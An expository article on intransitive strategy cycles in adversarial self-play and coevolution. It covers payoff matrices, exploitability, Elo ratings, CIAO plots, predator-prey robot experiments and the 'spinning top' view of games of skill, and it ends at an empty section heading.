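# Intransitive strategy cycles in adversarial self-play and the predictability of which AI wins

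## What it means for strategies to beat each other in a cycle

An intransitive cycle is a set of strategies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or a longer loop of the same kind. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by competing with themselves, and in a game with cycles, such a program can keep beating its earlier versions without becoming any harder to beat. Cycles also make results harder to forecast. If program A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a forecaster who has never seen A play C will expect A to win, but that prediction is reliable only if the three programs don't form a cycle.

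In the 1950s, when AI was a new field, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved its judgment of positions by playing against itself (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021, *Student of Games*). TD-Gammon later reached master level in backgammon the same way, as did AlphaZero in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

### Games, strategies and the payoff matrix

A game between two players is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Two-player poker is also zero-sum if the score is counted in chips. A trade negotiation is not zero-sum, since both sides can gain.

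A strategy here is a complete plan of play that specifies a move for every position that could come up. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a mapping from the states of a game to actions. In tic-tac-toe, a strategy for the player who moves first consists of an opening square, a reply to each of the opponent's eight possible answers, and so on until the board is full. A neural network with fixed weights is also a strategy, because it produces a move (or a set of probabilities over moves) for any position. Two saved versions of the same program are therefore different strategies, and we can ask which beats the other.

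If both players have complete plans and the game involves no chance, the outcome follows from the plans alone. That makes it possible to write even a very long game as a table, the payoff matrix, with the result of every strategy against every other. (For games like chess, where moving first is an advantage, Czarnecki and colleagues count a pairing as two games, one from each side.) The full table for chess is far too large for anyone to write down, so researchers take a few dozen programs, play them all against each other and study the small table that results. Rock-paper-scissors fits into nine cells. The numbers are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

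| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The +1s form a cycle in which paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Each row adds up to zero, so no choice does better than the others against an opponent who is equally likely to play any of the three.

In another game, each player names a whole number from 1 to 10 and the higher number wins. Its matrix is also full of +1s and −1s, but the strategies can be ranked in a single order, so 7 beats 6 and everything that 6 beats. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game transitive when A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C, and non-transitive when at least one trio breaks the rule. Because one trio is enough, a forecaster who knows only that a game is non-transitive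 knows very little about how often the cycles will matter.

Most real contests involve chance, so the matrix holds win rates instead of certain results. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) subtracts one half from the probability of winning. A program that wins 60% of its games against another gets +0.1 in that cell, and the other gets −0.1. If A wins 60% against B, B wins 60% against C and C wins 60% against A, the three form a cycle, even though any single match could go either way.

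Cycles can also go unnoticed. Someone who has seen only rock and paper played would reasonably conclude that paper is the better strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a program that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet, and that without further assumptions about the game, nobody can rule this out from a finite set of players.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

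A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mix of opponents. The best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Paper loses every round to scissors, however, so the best response depends on the opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option one third of the time. Against an opponent who does this, rock wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, for an average of 0. Paper and scissors also average 0, as does any mix of the three, so neither player gains by switching. Other combinations of strategies are not equilibria, because at least one player can gain by changing. For example, if one player favours rock, the other does better by favouring paper.

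Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that kind of safety. Schmid and colleagues define it as the average amount a player loses to a best response, relative to what an equilibrium strategy would get. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0.

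Nobody can compute a true best response in a game as large as Go. Researchers usually freeze the program instead and train a new opponent solely to beat it. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a study of ways to stabilise self-play, does this for its larger games. This method can underestimate how exploitable the program is but cannot overestimate it, because a better-trained opponent might win where this one failed.

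A strategy with low exploitability can still win little. A player who sticks to the equal mix will average 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would score a point every round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) treats that difference as what a player gives up by playing the equilibrium against a fixed opponent with a weakness. The winner of a tournament therefore depends partly on who else enters. If most entrants play rock, paper will finish first with an exploitability of 1, and the unbeatable equal mix will finish somewhere in the middle.

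### Self-play, and a learner that goes nowhere

Self-play trains a program against itself or its own earlier versions. In the simplest form, which Zhang and colleagues call vanilla self-play, the opponent is always the latest version. Self-play is attractive because the program always has an opponent of about its own level, and no one has to supply expert games or build a series of increasingly strong opponents.

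An idealised version of the procedure is called iterated best response. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes it as starting from an arbitrary strategy, finding a best response to it, then a best response to that, and so on until the computing budget runs out. The last strategy found is the output. The example below applies the procedure to rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock.

| Version | Plays | Against the previous version | Against the version before that | Exploitability |
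|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | – | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | Wins | Loses | 1 |

Version 2 plays paper, which beats version 1's rock, and version 3 plays scissors, which beats paper. Version 4 has to beat scissors, so it plays rock, and the learner is back where it started. This cycle can continue indefinitely. By version 100, the learner has won all 99 of the training procedure's comparisons, each against the version immediately before. But version 100 plays rock again, so it would only draw with version 1, and the learner's exploitability has stayed at the maximum throughout.

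A learner in the number-naming game that starts at 1 and raises its number by one each time also beats its predecessor at every step. For the first nine steps, its record is identical to that of the rock-paper-scissors learner, but this learner is improving, and at 10 it reaches a strategy that nothing beats. Wins against the previous version are therefore not enough to tell progress from going in circles. In this example, a match against an older version is enough, because the rock-paper-scissors learner's third version, scissors, loses to its first, rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on a hidden assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. That assumption holds in transitive games and fails in others.

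This learner is a simplification, since real programs do not leap from pure rock to pure paper but adjust their probabilities a little at a time, in whichever direction would have raised the payoff. Even then, Savcı explains, when both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their strategies circle around the equilibrium and never settle on it, although the average of all the strategies they pass through does converge. In the table above, too, each version is as exploitable as a strategy can be, yet over any three consecutive versions the learner plays rock, paper and scissors once each, which is the equilibrium mix. Fictitious play, an older procedure, uses this idea by having the learner respond to a mix of all the earlier strategies and not only to the most recent one.

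### Coevolution

A similar process has a longer history in evolutionary computing, where programs improve by mutation and selection. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate with a fixed formula, while coevolution scores it through contests with other candidates that are also evolving. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, use coevolution for attackers and defenders of a simulated computer network. They describe the method as two evolutionary algorithms that run separately except at the scoring step, where a member of one population competes against a member of the other and the result measures the fitness of both.

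The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* presents this as an approach to problems that have no available scoring function. Nobody can write a formula for how good an attacker is in general, but it is easy to see whether it got past a particular defender. However, the defenders are changing too, so if an attacker's score rises, the attackers may have improved or the defenders may have got worse. A flat score could mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same rate.

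In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain how two competing populations can return to their original strategies. Their experiments use predator and prey robots. Suppose the predators start with strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators respond with D, which beats C. But B, the prey's original strategy, beats D, so the prey return to B and the predators return to A. This loop of four strategies (A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A) alternates between predators and prey, which never compete with their own kind. Simione and Nolfi also cite the side-blotched lizard, in whose populations biologists have found this type of cycling.

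They also distinguish three kinds of progress that are often conflated. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones too, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents, including new ones. The predators in the example make local progress each time they change strategy, but they have made no global progress by the time the cycle returns to its start.

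### One number per player

Outside the laboratory, the usual way to summarise who beats whom is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It gives each player a single number, R, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If a player rated 1600 faces one rated 1400, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.32, the stronger player's chance of winning is 1/1.32, or about 76%. Where draws are possible, this figure is an expected score, with a draw worth half a win. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected, so over many matches the ratings drift towards values that fit the results.

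The system is useful because rating differences add up. If a third player is rated 1200, the formula gives the 1600 player a 91% chance of beating them, even if the two have never met, because it uses only the 400-point gap. A few matches per player are therefore enough to forecast every possible pairing.

Elo ratings assume that one number per player is enough. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) notes that this amounts to assuming that "more likely to win against" is a transitive relation. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption, because no three numbers can put paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors.

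Hardly any contest that people care about is purely transitive or purely cyclic, as the number-naming game and rock-paper-scissors are. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they add that few games have only one. Researchers disagree about how much of a real contest is strength and how much is matchup. Balduzzi and colleagues represent the view that cycles are pervasive, so self-play can easily go in circles and searching for a single best player is often a mistake. Czarnecki and colleagues answer that skill outweighs cycles in the games people actually play, and that cycles are most common among middling strategies and rarer towards the top. On a third view, for which Savcı's results are recent evidence, much depends on the training method, since learners that cycle endlessly under naive self-play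 can settle down in the same game once they are anchored to their own past strategies.

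## The case that adversarial training goes in circles

The view that cycles are pervasive comes largely from people who tried to start an arms race and failed. In the 1990s, several groups coevolved simulated predators and prey, hoping that each side's improvements would force the other to improve indefinitely. Simione and Nolfi write that the populations usually kept abandoning strategies and later rediscovering similar ones. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), which proposes a way to stabilise such systems, still describes intransitivity as prevalent when populations coevolve.

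### Scores against changing opponents

Part of the difficulty was that scores alone didn't show whether an arms race was under way. In an extreme example, from Simione and Nolfi's most successful runs, the predators' average score against prey of their own generation fell over time. But when the researchers tested predators from different generations against the same late-generation prey, the later predators generally did better. Their scores had fallen because the prey had improved too.

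Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". An observer cannot tell from the graph alone whether the populations are progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

Populations can drift even though these algorithms select the best performers in every generation, because selection needs differences in score. Suppose the prey discover a hiding place that defeats every current predator. All the prey now score 100% and all the predators score 0%, so the scores no longer distinguish good predators from bad ones, and the algorithm is in effect choosing parents at random. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this disengagement. Both populations then drift, and may lose abilities they had, until a mutation produces a predator that can win or a prey that can lose.

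### Playing today's champion against the past

Cliff and Miller proposed a way round the problem in 1995. Unlike natural evolution, a simulation can save past generations for later contests. Once a run has finished, the researcher takes the best individual of each generation in one population and plays it against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. The results go into a grid, with darker shading for bigger wins. Cliff and Miller called this a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". Steady progress makes the shading change smoothly across the grid, because the current champion wins more easily against older opponents, while a regular cycle produces diagonal bands.

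A small example is the self-play learner that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It has only one population, so it plays against its own earlier versions.

| | v. 1 | v. 2 | v. 3 | v. 4 | v. 5 | v. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 (paper) | Win | | | | | |
| Version 3 (scissors) | Loss | Win | | | | |
| Version 4 (rock) | Draw | Loss | Win | | | |
| Version 5 (paper) | Win | Draw | Loss | Win | | |
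| Version 6 (scissors) | Loss | Win | Draw | Loss | Win | |
| Version 7 (rock) | Draw | Loss | Win | Draw | Loss | Win |

Every result along a given diagonal is the same. Each version beats the one before it, loses to the one two versions back and draws with the one three versions back. In the game where the higher number wins, every result in the triangle would be a win.

Real plots are rarely this tidy, and Cartlidge and Bullock wanted to know why. They coevolved two populations of players of rock-paper-scissors, a game in which they could expect cycles. In their first experiment, a player consisted of three probabilities, one for each move, and mutations changed these slightly. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot showed the expected diagonal bands.

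In the second experiment, each player was a small machine whose next move depended on its opponent's last one. A single mutation could now transform a player's behaviour or leave it unchanged, and a useful reply could take a long time to find. At one point, the champions of one population were playing rock against opponents who played paper, and they took 14 generations to find the obvious reply, scissors. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the bands were replaced by a patchwork of rectangles that looked like tartan.

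Then Cartlidge and Bullock turned off selection, so that players reproduced at random, regardless of score. The plot still showed a tartan pattern, even though nothing was cycling any more.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature. Ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Researchers had sometimes taken tartan as a sign of cycling. It is evidence against steady progress, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an irregular cycle or drift. The published plots are therefore better evidence that arms races often fail to develop than that programs go in circles, and the eight that showed progress are evidence against both claims.

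An irregular cycle is also more predictable than drift. In the second experiment, whenever one population's champions settled on rock, the other population's champions moved to paper next. A forecaster who knew the cycle could have predicted the next strategy, but not the generation in which it would appear. Under drift, knowing one population's strategy did not help predict the other's.

### Robots that kept rediscovering the same tricks

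Showing that a population is cycling therefore requires looking at the strategies themselves. Nolfi and Floreano did this in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), using simulated versions of the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in a square arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view, while the prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast. Both had eight infrared sensors with a range of only three or four centimetres. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 time steps (at most 50 seconds on the real robot). The winner got 1 point and the loser 0.

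A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution could change only the network's numerical settings. The experiment used 100 predators and 100 prey. In each generation, every robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations, and the 20 highest scorers produced five mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this for 100 generations and repeated the process ten times.

Afterwards they played every generation's champion against the opposing champions of all 100 generations. Average performance over the ten repetitions did not rise. Individual runs had stretches in which both sides improved, followed by sudden drops. Nolfi and Floreano examined the robots' behavior and found two broad strategies on each side.

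| Strategy | What it beats | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Prey that keeps still near a wall | The prey's sensors have blind spots and a very short range |
| Prey keeps moving fast | Predator that chases | The prey is twice as fast |
| Predator waits and strikes only at close range | Prey that keeps moving fast | The prey sooner or later drives up to it |
| Prey keeps still near a wall | Predator that waits | Neither robot approaches the other |

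In the run with the best results, the prey discovered fast driving in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and took it up again in generations 58 and 98. The predators first adopted a waiting strategy in generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57. The prey usually switched first and the predators followed.

The prey also found a combination of their two strategies, circling quietly until they sensed a predator and then racing off. In principle this works against both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors at the left and right rear, so a predator coming from there often got too close before they detected it.

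These cycles waste effort, since the robots keep relearning what their ancestors knew. They also make selection less reliable. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* points out that the algorithm may discard a strong strategy because it looked weak when tested in an unfavourable phase of the cycle.

Longer training does not necessarily produce better strategies. Simione and Nolfi returned to predator and prey robots two decades later and ran ordinary coevolution for 150,000 generations, in five repetitions. They found no evidence that robots from later generations were better, either against past opponents or in general.

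### Beating one's ancestors and being better

One remedy is to stop programs from forgetting. Nolfi and Floreano tried this in a second experiment, where each robot faced ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations instead of the last ten. This method is an early form of population training, and its inventors, Rosin and Belew, called the stored collection a Hall of Fame. With this change, the champions' performance against opponents from the whole run climbed steadily and came close to the maximum.

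Nolfi and Floreano then did something that a plot of a single run can't do, and played robots from the two experiments against each other. The robots trained against the Hall of Fame tended to be better, but by less than their much improved records had suggested. In a later version, where the prey also had a camera, the mismatch was worse. Hall of Fame training again gave the more impressive rise within its own runs. In direct matches, however, its robots did not outperform the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones tended to come out ahead. (Results varied a good deal between repetitions, so this is evidence against a clear advantage for the Hall of Fame, and only weak evidence for a disadvantage.)

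Miconi and Channon use this result in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* to argue that historical progress does not guarantee global progress, which they call overall superiority. The Hall of Fame robots had made more historical progress without a comparable lead in direct matches.

A program's past opponents are a poor sample of all opponents because they come from one run and share whatever habits that run produced. Simione and Nolfi, citing work by Miconi, compare the problem to overfitting, in which a learner does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. Cartlidge describes another problem with a growing archive. As stored opponents come to outnumber those still evolving, programs are tested mostly against a fixed set, which removes the reason for using coevolution.

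Miconi and Channon also ran their own contests, in which two creatures made of jointed blocks fight for possession of a cube. The contest was not designed to be cyclic. They took champions from every tenth generation of a 500-generation run and played them all against each other. In one run, a group of champions on one side, from around generations 410 to 430, lost to only two of the sampled champions on the other side, from about generations 310 and 460. Most of the champions that evolved after generation 310 therefore could not beat opponents that their own ancestor could.

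They recommend testing individuals against opponents from separate evolutionary runs. The same caution applies to any program that learns by self-play. If a new version beats all the old ones, its developers have shown historical progress, but that is weak evidence about how it will do against a program that someone else trained. Forecasters usually want to predict matches between separately trained programs.

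### How a run of wins can lead nowhere, or down

Cycles can also arise in much simpler games, without the sensors or small arena that might have caused the robots' troubles. In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied coevolution in number games, where a strategy is just one or more numbers. In the intransitive version, a strategy is a pair of numbers. Two strategies are compared on whichever number they differ on least, and the one with the higher value wins.

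| Match | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | Number that counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) v. (4,5) | 3 | 1 | Second: 6 v. 5 | (1,6) |
| (4,5) v. (2,4) | 2 | 1 | Second: 5 v. 4 | (4,5) |
| (2,4) v. (1,6) | 1 | 2 | First: 2 v. 1 | (2,4) |

So (1,6) beats (4,5), which beats (2,4), which beats (1,6). The cycle exists only because the number with the smaller gap decides each match. If the number with the larger gap decided it, the pair with the higher total would always win, and all the strategies could be ranked in a single order.

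Unlike rock-paper-scissors, this game has room for improvement, because a pair that is higher on both numbers always wins. But a learner that always beats its predecessor can still get steadily worse. Suppose it starts at (6,6) and moves to (7,3), which wins because the smaller gap is on the first number. Next it moves to (4,4), which beats (7,3) on the second number. Then (5,1) beats (4,4), and (2,2) beats (5,1). After four wins in a row, the learner has gone from (6,6) to (2,2), which is worse on both numbers.

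Simione and Nolfi list Watson and Pollack's study among those in which populations kept returning to strategies they had abandoned.

Cycles can also arise between strategies that look equally good. *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice* (2022) models competing species as dice, with the higher roll winning. Die A has the faces 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, die B has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and die C has 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The faces of each die add up to 21, so all three have the same average roll, and the averages can't be used to predict which die is likely to win. Yet A beats B with probability 7/12, B beats C with probability 7/12, and C beats A with probability 25/36.

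Balduzzi and colleagues distilled the problem into what they call the disc game. A strategy is a point in a disc around the origin, with two coordinates. When v = (v₁, v₂) meets w = (w₁, w₂), the payoff to v is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

A positive number is a win for v. Swapping the players flips the sign, so the game is zero-sum. The payoff is the product of the two points' distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. Wins therefore range from slight near the centre to decisive near the rim. Each strategy beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it, measured anticlockwise, and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. Three points at equal distances from the centre, a third of a turn apart, reproduce rock-paper-scissors.

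Suppose a learner plays best responses in a disc of radius 1, starting from (1, 0). Its best response is (0, −1), which wins by 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1. The best response to that is (−1, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 0) again. Each move beats the previous position by 1, the largest possible margin, and the fourth returns the learner to its starting point. The learner also circles if it takes smaller steps, because the direction of fastest improvement against a copy of itself is always at right angles to the line from the centre to its current position.

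Against an opponent drawn evenly from the whole disc, every strategy averages exactly zero because its wins and losses cancel, so the player has nothing to improve. Balduzzi and colleagues use this property to define a cyclic game, and they conclude that a single player's performance in such a game is meaningless. In a purely transitive game, the payoff is the difference between two ratings, f(v) − f(w), so a player who gains 0.1 against one opponent gains 0.1 against all of them, regardless of whom it trained against.

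Anyone who knows both players' coordinates in the disc game can still predict the result of every match, but one number per player isn't enough to do so.

### Escalation and fluctuation in nature

Biologists see the same two patterns in arms races in nature. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes them by what decides an encounter. In an escalating race, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits on a single scale, such as the strength of a newt's poison and a garter snake's resistance to it, so each side does better by having more of its trait. A transitive game has the same structure, with a payoff equal to the difference between the players' ratings.

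In a fluctuating race, the outcome depends on whether the attacker's traits match the victim's. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage. A rare type then spreads until it is common and the parasites adapt to it, so neither side makes lasting gains. Water fleas and their parasites behave this way. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a chase, in which the victim keeps evolving new traits to escape and the attacker follows.

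The same pair of opponents can improve for a while and then start to cycle. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved in the laboratory alongside a virus that infects it, the bacteria at first became resistant to more and more viruses, and the viruses became able to infect more and more bacteria. Later, specialised types replaced one another with no further overall gain, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacteria's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarcer and resistance reduces fitness more, this turnover occurred from the start.

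If trained programs behave similarly, a run of clearly stronger versions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be stronger too. The biological evidence doesn't show how often this happens in software, where extra ability need not come with the same kind of drawback. But it suggests that a contest can be cyclic at some times and not at others.

### Games that someone built to cycle

Much of the evidence for pervasive cycling comes from games that are tiny or that researchers chose because they cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock used rock-paper-scissors for that reason, and the disc game is cyclic by definition. These examples prove that a program can win at every step of its training without making overall progress, which refutes any general guarantee that self-play leads to improvement. They don't show how often this happens in games that people play for other reasons.

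The same goes for the main experiments of Balduzzi and colleagues. They compared self-play with three methods that train against a collection of earlier programs, and self-play did worst. But they describe both games they used as highly nontransitive. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. Whoever has more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, (4,4,2) beats (6,3,1), which beats (5,0,5), which beats (4,4,2).

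The comparison also pitted only the last program from self-play against whole collections of programs from the other methods. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the programs that self-play had produced, self-play did slightly better than two of the three other methods in Blotto, though it remained last in the other game. Discarding the earlier versions therefore accounted for some of its poor showing in Blotto.

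The predator and prey robots are harder to dismiss, since Nolfi and Floreano were looking for arms races and had not set out to build a cycle. But the robots were very simple. The prey's entire controller had 20 connections and two thresholds. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera and changed nothing else, both sides improved over the generations, even without a Hall of Fame. They argue that prey with poor senses soon reached the limit of what either strategy could do and could then escape a good predator only by switching strategies, while prey with the camera had room to refine the strategy they already had.

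A richer environment, in which the robots had to cope with five different arenas, helped less. Average performance rose slightly for about 20 generations and then levelled off.

This concession is serious because modern neural networks have far more room for refinement than a controller with 20 connections. If cycles set in when one side can no longer improve within its current strategy, larger networks might delay them for a long time. Simione and Nolfi also weaken the case. They changed the selection rule so that a new robot survived only if it did well against the whole opposing population, including the many opponents it had not trained against. Predators then kept making general progress until about generation 80,000, and prey until about generation 120,000. Ordinary coevolution had made no general progress on the same task, so the game itself did not prevent it.

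Despite this progress, the robots with the best records against past opponents were still highly exploitable. In a further test, Nolfi and Floreano froze the best robots from their experiments and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. Against the basic robots, the prey with cameras and the robots from the five arenas, the new opponents always reached perfect or nearly perfect scores within 100 generations. Coevolution produced prey that were hard to counter only in a more complex setting, with lamps on the robots, light sensors and an arena full of obstacles. In eight of ten attempts there, predators evolved from scratch caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. Prey evolved from scratch could still learn to escape the best predators.

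Nolfi and Floreano concluded that some tasks, not only in robotics, may have no strategy that is good against every opponent. In such tasks, any single strategy, however sophisticated, will lose to some simple specialist. If so, a population can do no better than switch to whatever beats its current opponent, and the resulting cycling is not a malfunction.

The best-supported part of the case is therefore that beating all its predecessors does not prove a program is good in general or hard to beat. The claim that cycles dominate most contests has much less support. It depends on the payoff matrices of games such as chess, Go and StarCraft, which nobody can work out from rock-paper-scissors or a pair of wheeled robots.

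## The case that skill outweighs cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues studied some of these games directly, though mostly in miniature versions. They argue that the games people choose to play are an unusual subset of all possible games. People keep playing a game only if practice helps them beat less experienced players, so skill has to matter a lot. They also lose interest if there is only one good way to play, so a popular game offers several styles with different strengths and weaknesses. Players of similar skill can then beat each other in cycles.

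Czarnecki and colleagues claim that this variety shrinks as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. There is also little variety among the weakest strategies, because few are bad enough to lose to everything. If a game's strategies are stacked with the strongest at the top, and the stack is wider where there is more cycling, it looks like a spinning top, with a bulge in the middle and a point at each end. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape Games of Skill.

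This is compatible with much of what Balduzzi and colleagues found (Balduzzi and Czarnecki worked on both papers). A game can have a huge number of cycles, as long as most of them are among mediocre strategies. If that is right, a forecaster can rely on ratings when the players are very strong or when one is clearly better, and needs to know about their styles mainly when two middling players meet.

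### Cycles in tic-tac-toe and Go

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that cycles are far more numerous than watching people play would suggest. They treat moves as messages. A player with four possible moves can use each to stand for a different message, so choosing one sends the opponent 2 bits of information. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible.

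For any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n players (rounded down to a whole number), the theorem guarantees that such a game contains a set of strategies with exactly those results. The only requirement is that one player's win is the other's loss.

Suppose we number the strategies and give each one a copy of a table that lists the winner of every pairing. When two strategies meet, each uses its opening moves to send its own number, reads the other's, and looks up the result. If the table has strategy 12 beating strategy 30, then 12 plays the rest of the game to win and 30 plays to lose. They can do this because both outcomes are still possible after the opening moves. Any table works, so we can choose one with a cycle that includes every strategy.

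Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because the first move ends the game. Czarnecki and colleagues worked through all of tic-tac-toe and found that it is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, tic-tac-toe contains every possible table of results among 47 strategies, including one with a cycle of length 47.

Go is too large for an exact figure, so "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" gives a lower bound. The players split the board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre point empty. Each player fills one half, one stone at a time, without any captures, and the order of the stones encodes a message. There are 180 × 179 × … × 1 possible orders, more than 2^1000. Once the halves are full, a player can still lose by resigning. Go is therefore at least 1000-bit communicative and contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. For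 video games such as StarCraft, the paper counts one bit for every tiny, harmless movement, so a ten-minute game at 60 movements a second allows 36,000 bits.

The construction also shows why these strategies are weak. A Go player who spends 180 moves filling half the board in a coded order, and then resigns if a table requires it, makes little effort to win. Strategies designed to lose are weaker still, so Czarnecki and colleagues place the coded ones in the thick middle of the spinning top. They don't expect people to play like this. The theorem therefore shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that anyone will encounter one.

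Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how the guaranteed cycle changes with skill. They restricted tic-tac-toe to programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead and recalculated the number of bits. The guaranteed cycle shrank quickly as the programs looked further ahead. This calculation covers every such strategy, so it doesn't depend on a sample. But the theorem gives only a minimum, which can be far too low. They built a toy game with 161 strategies for which the theorem guarantees only win-loss tables of four strategies, but the game contains hundreds of cycles. A shrinking minimum is therefore weak evidence that the cycles are disappearing.

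### Layers and clusters

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a game's strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers grow or stay the same size until the largest one, then shrink.

Strategies in real games rarely sort so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser method called Nash clustering. They first find the Nash equilibrium for all the strategies in the table. The strategies with positive probability in that equilibrium form the top cluster. They then remove those strategies, find the equilibrium for the rest to get the next cluster, and repeat until none remain. When there are several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.

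Here is a small invented example. The numbers are again the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Expert | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Novice | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Expert beats every other strategy, so the equilibrium is to play Expert every time, and Expert forms the top cluster alone. Among the remaining four strategies, the equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Novice averages −1/3 against that mix, so it is left out of the second cluster and forms the third. The clusters therefore have one, three and one members, which is a small example of the spinning-top shape.

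Novice beats Rock even though Novice belongs to a lower cluster. This could not happen between layers in a layered game, so the layers here would be Expert alone and the other four together. Nash clustering guarantees only that a cluster as a whole, playing its best mix, does at least as well as any cluster below it. A forecaster who knew only the clusters would wrongly predict that Rock beats Novice.

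Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycling. Two strategies that always draw with each other can share a cluster without being part of any cycle, so it helps to count three-way cycles as well.

### How many opponents a learner needs

Population training can reach the top of a layered game. Suppose a learner stores a fixed number of strategies and replaces one only when a new strategy beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this works if the collection is large enough. While all its members are below the widest layer, the collection must be at least as large as that layer. Once its best member is above the widest layer, the collection must be at least as large as that member's layer.

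A new strategy that beats the whole collection also beats its best member, so it can't come from a lower layer than that member. It may come from the same layer, as paper does when it replaces rock. But if the collection includes that entire layer, no strategy in the layer can beat all of it, so the next new strategy must come from a higher layer. In the example, a learner that stores only one opponent could cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely. If it stores all three, only Expert beats them all. Similarly, if the collection contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats the whole collection belongs to a better cluster.

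The required population size falls as the learner improves, because the layers above the bulge get smaller. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this explains why some famous programs succeeded with simple self-play. A program that starts by imitating human experts, or that searches ahead before each move, may begin above the bulge and avoid the worst of the cycles. However, nobody can use the theorem to choose a population size in advance, because measuring the widest layer would require analyzing the entire game, which would be enough to solve it.

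### The nine-game study

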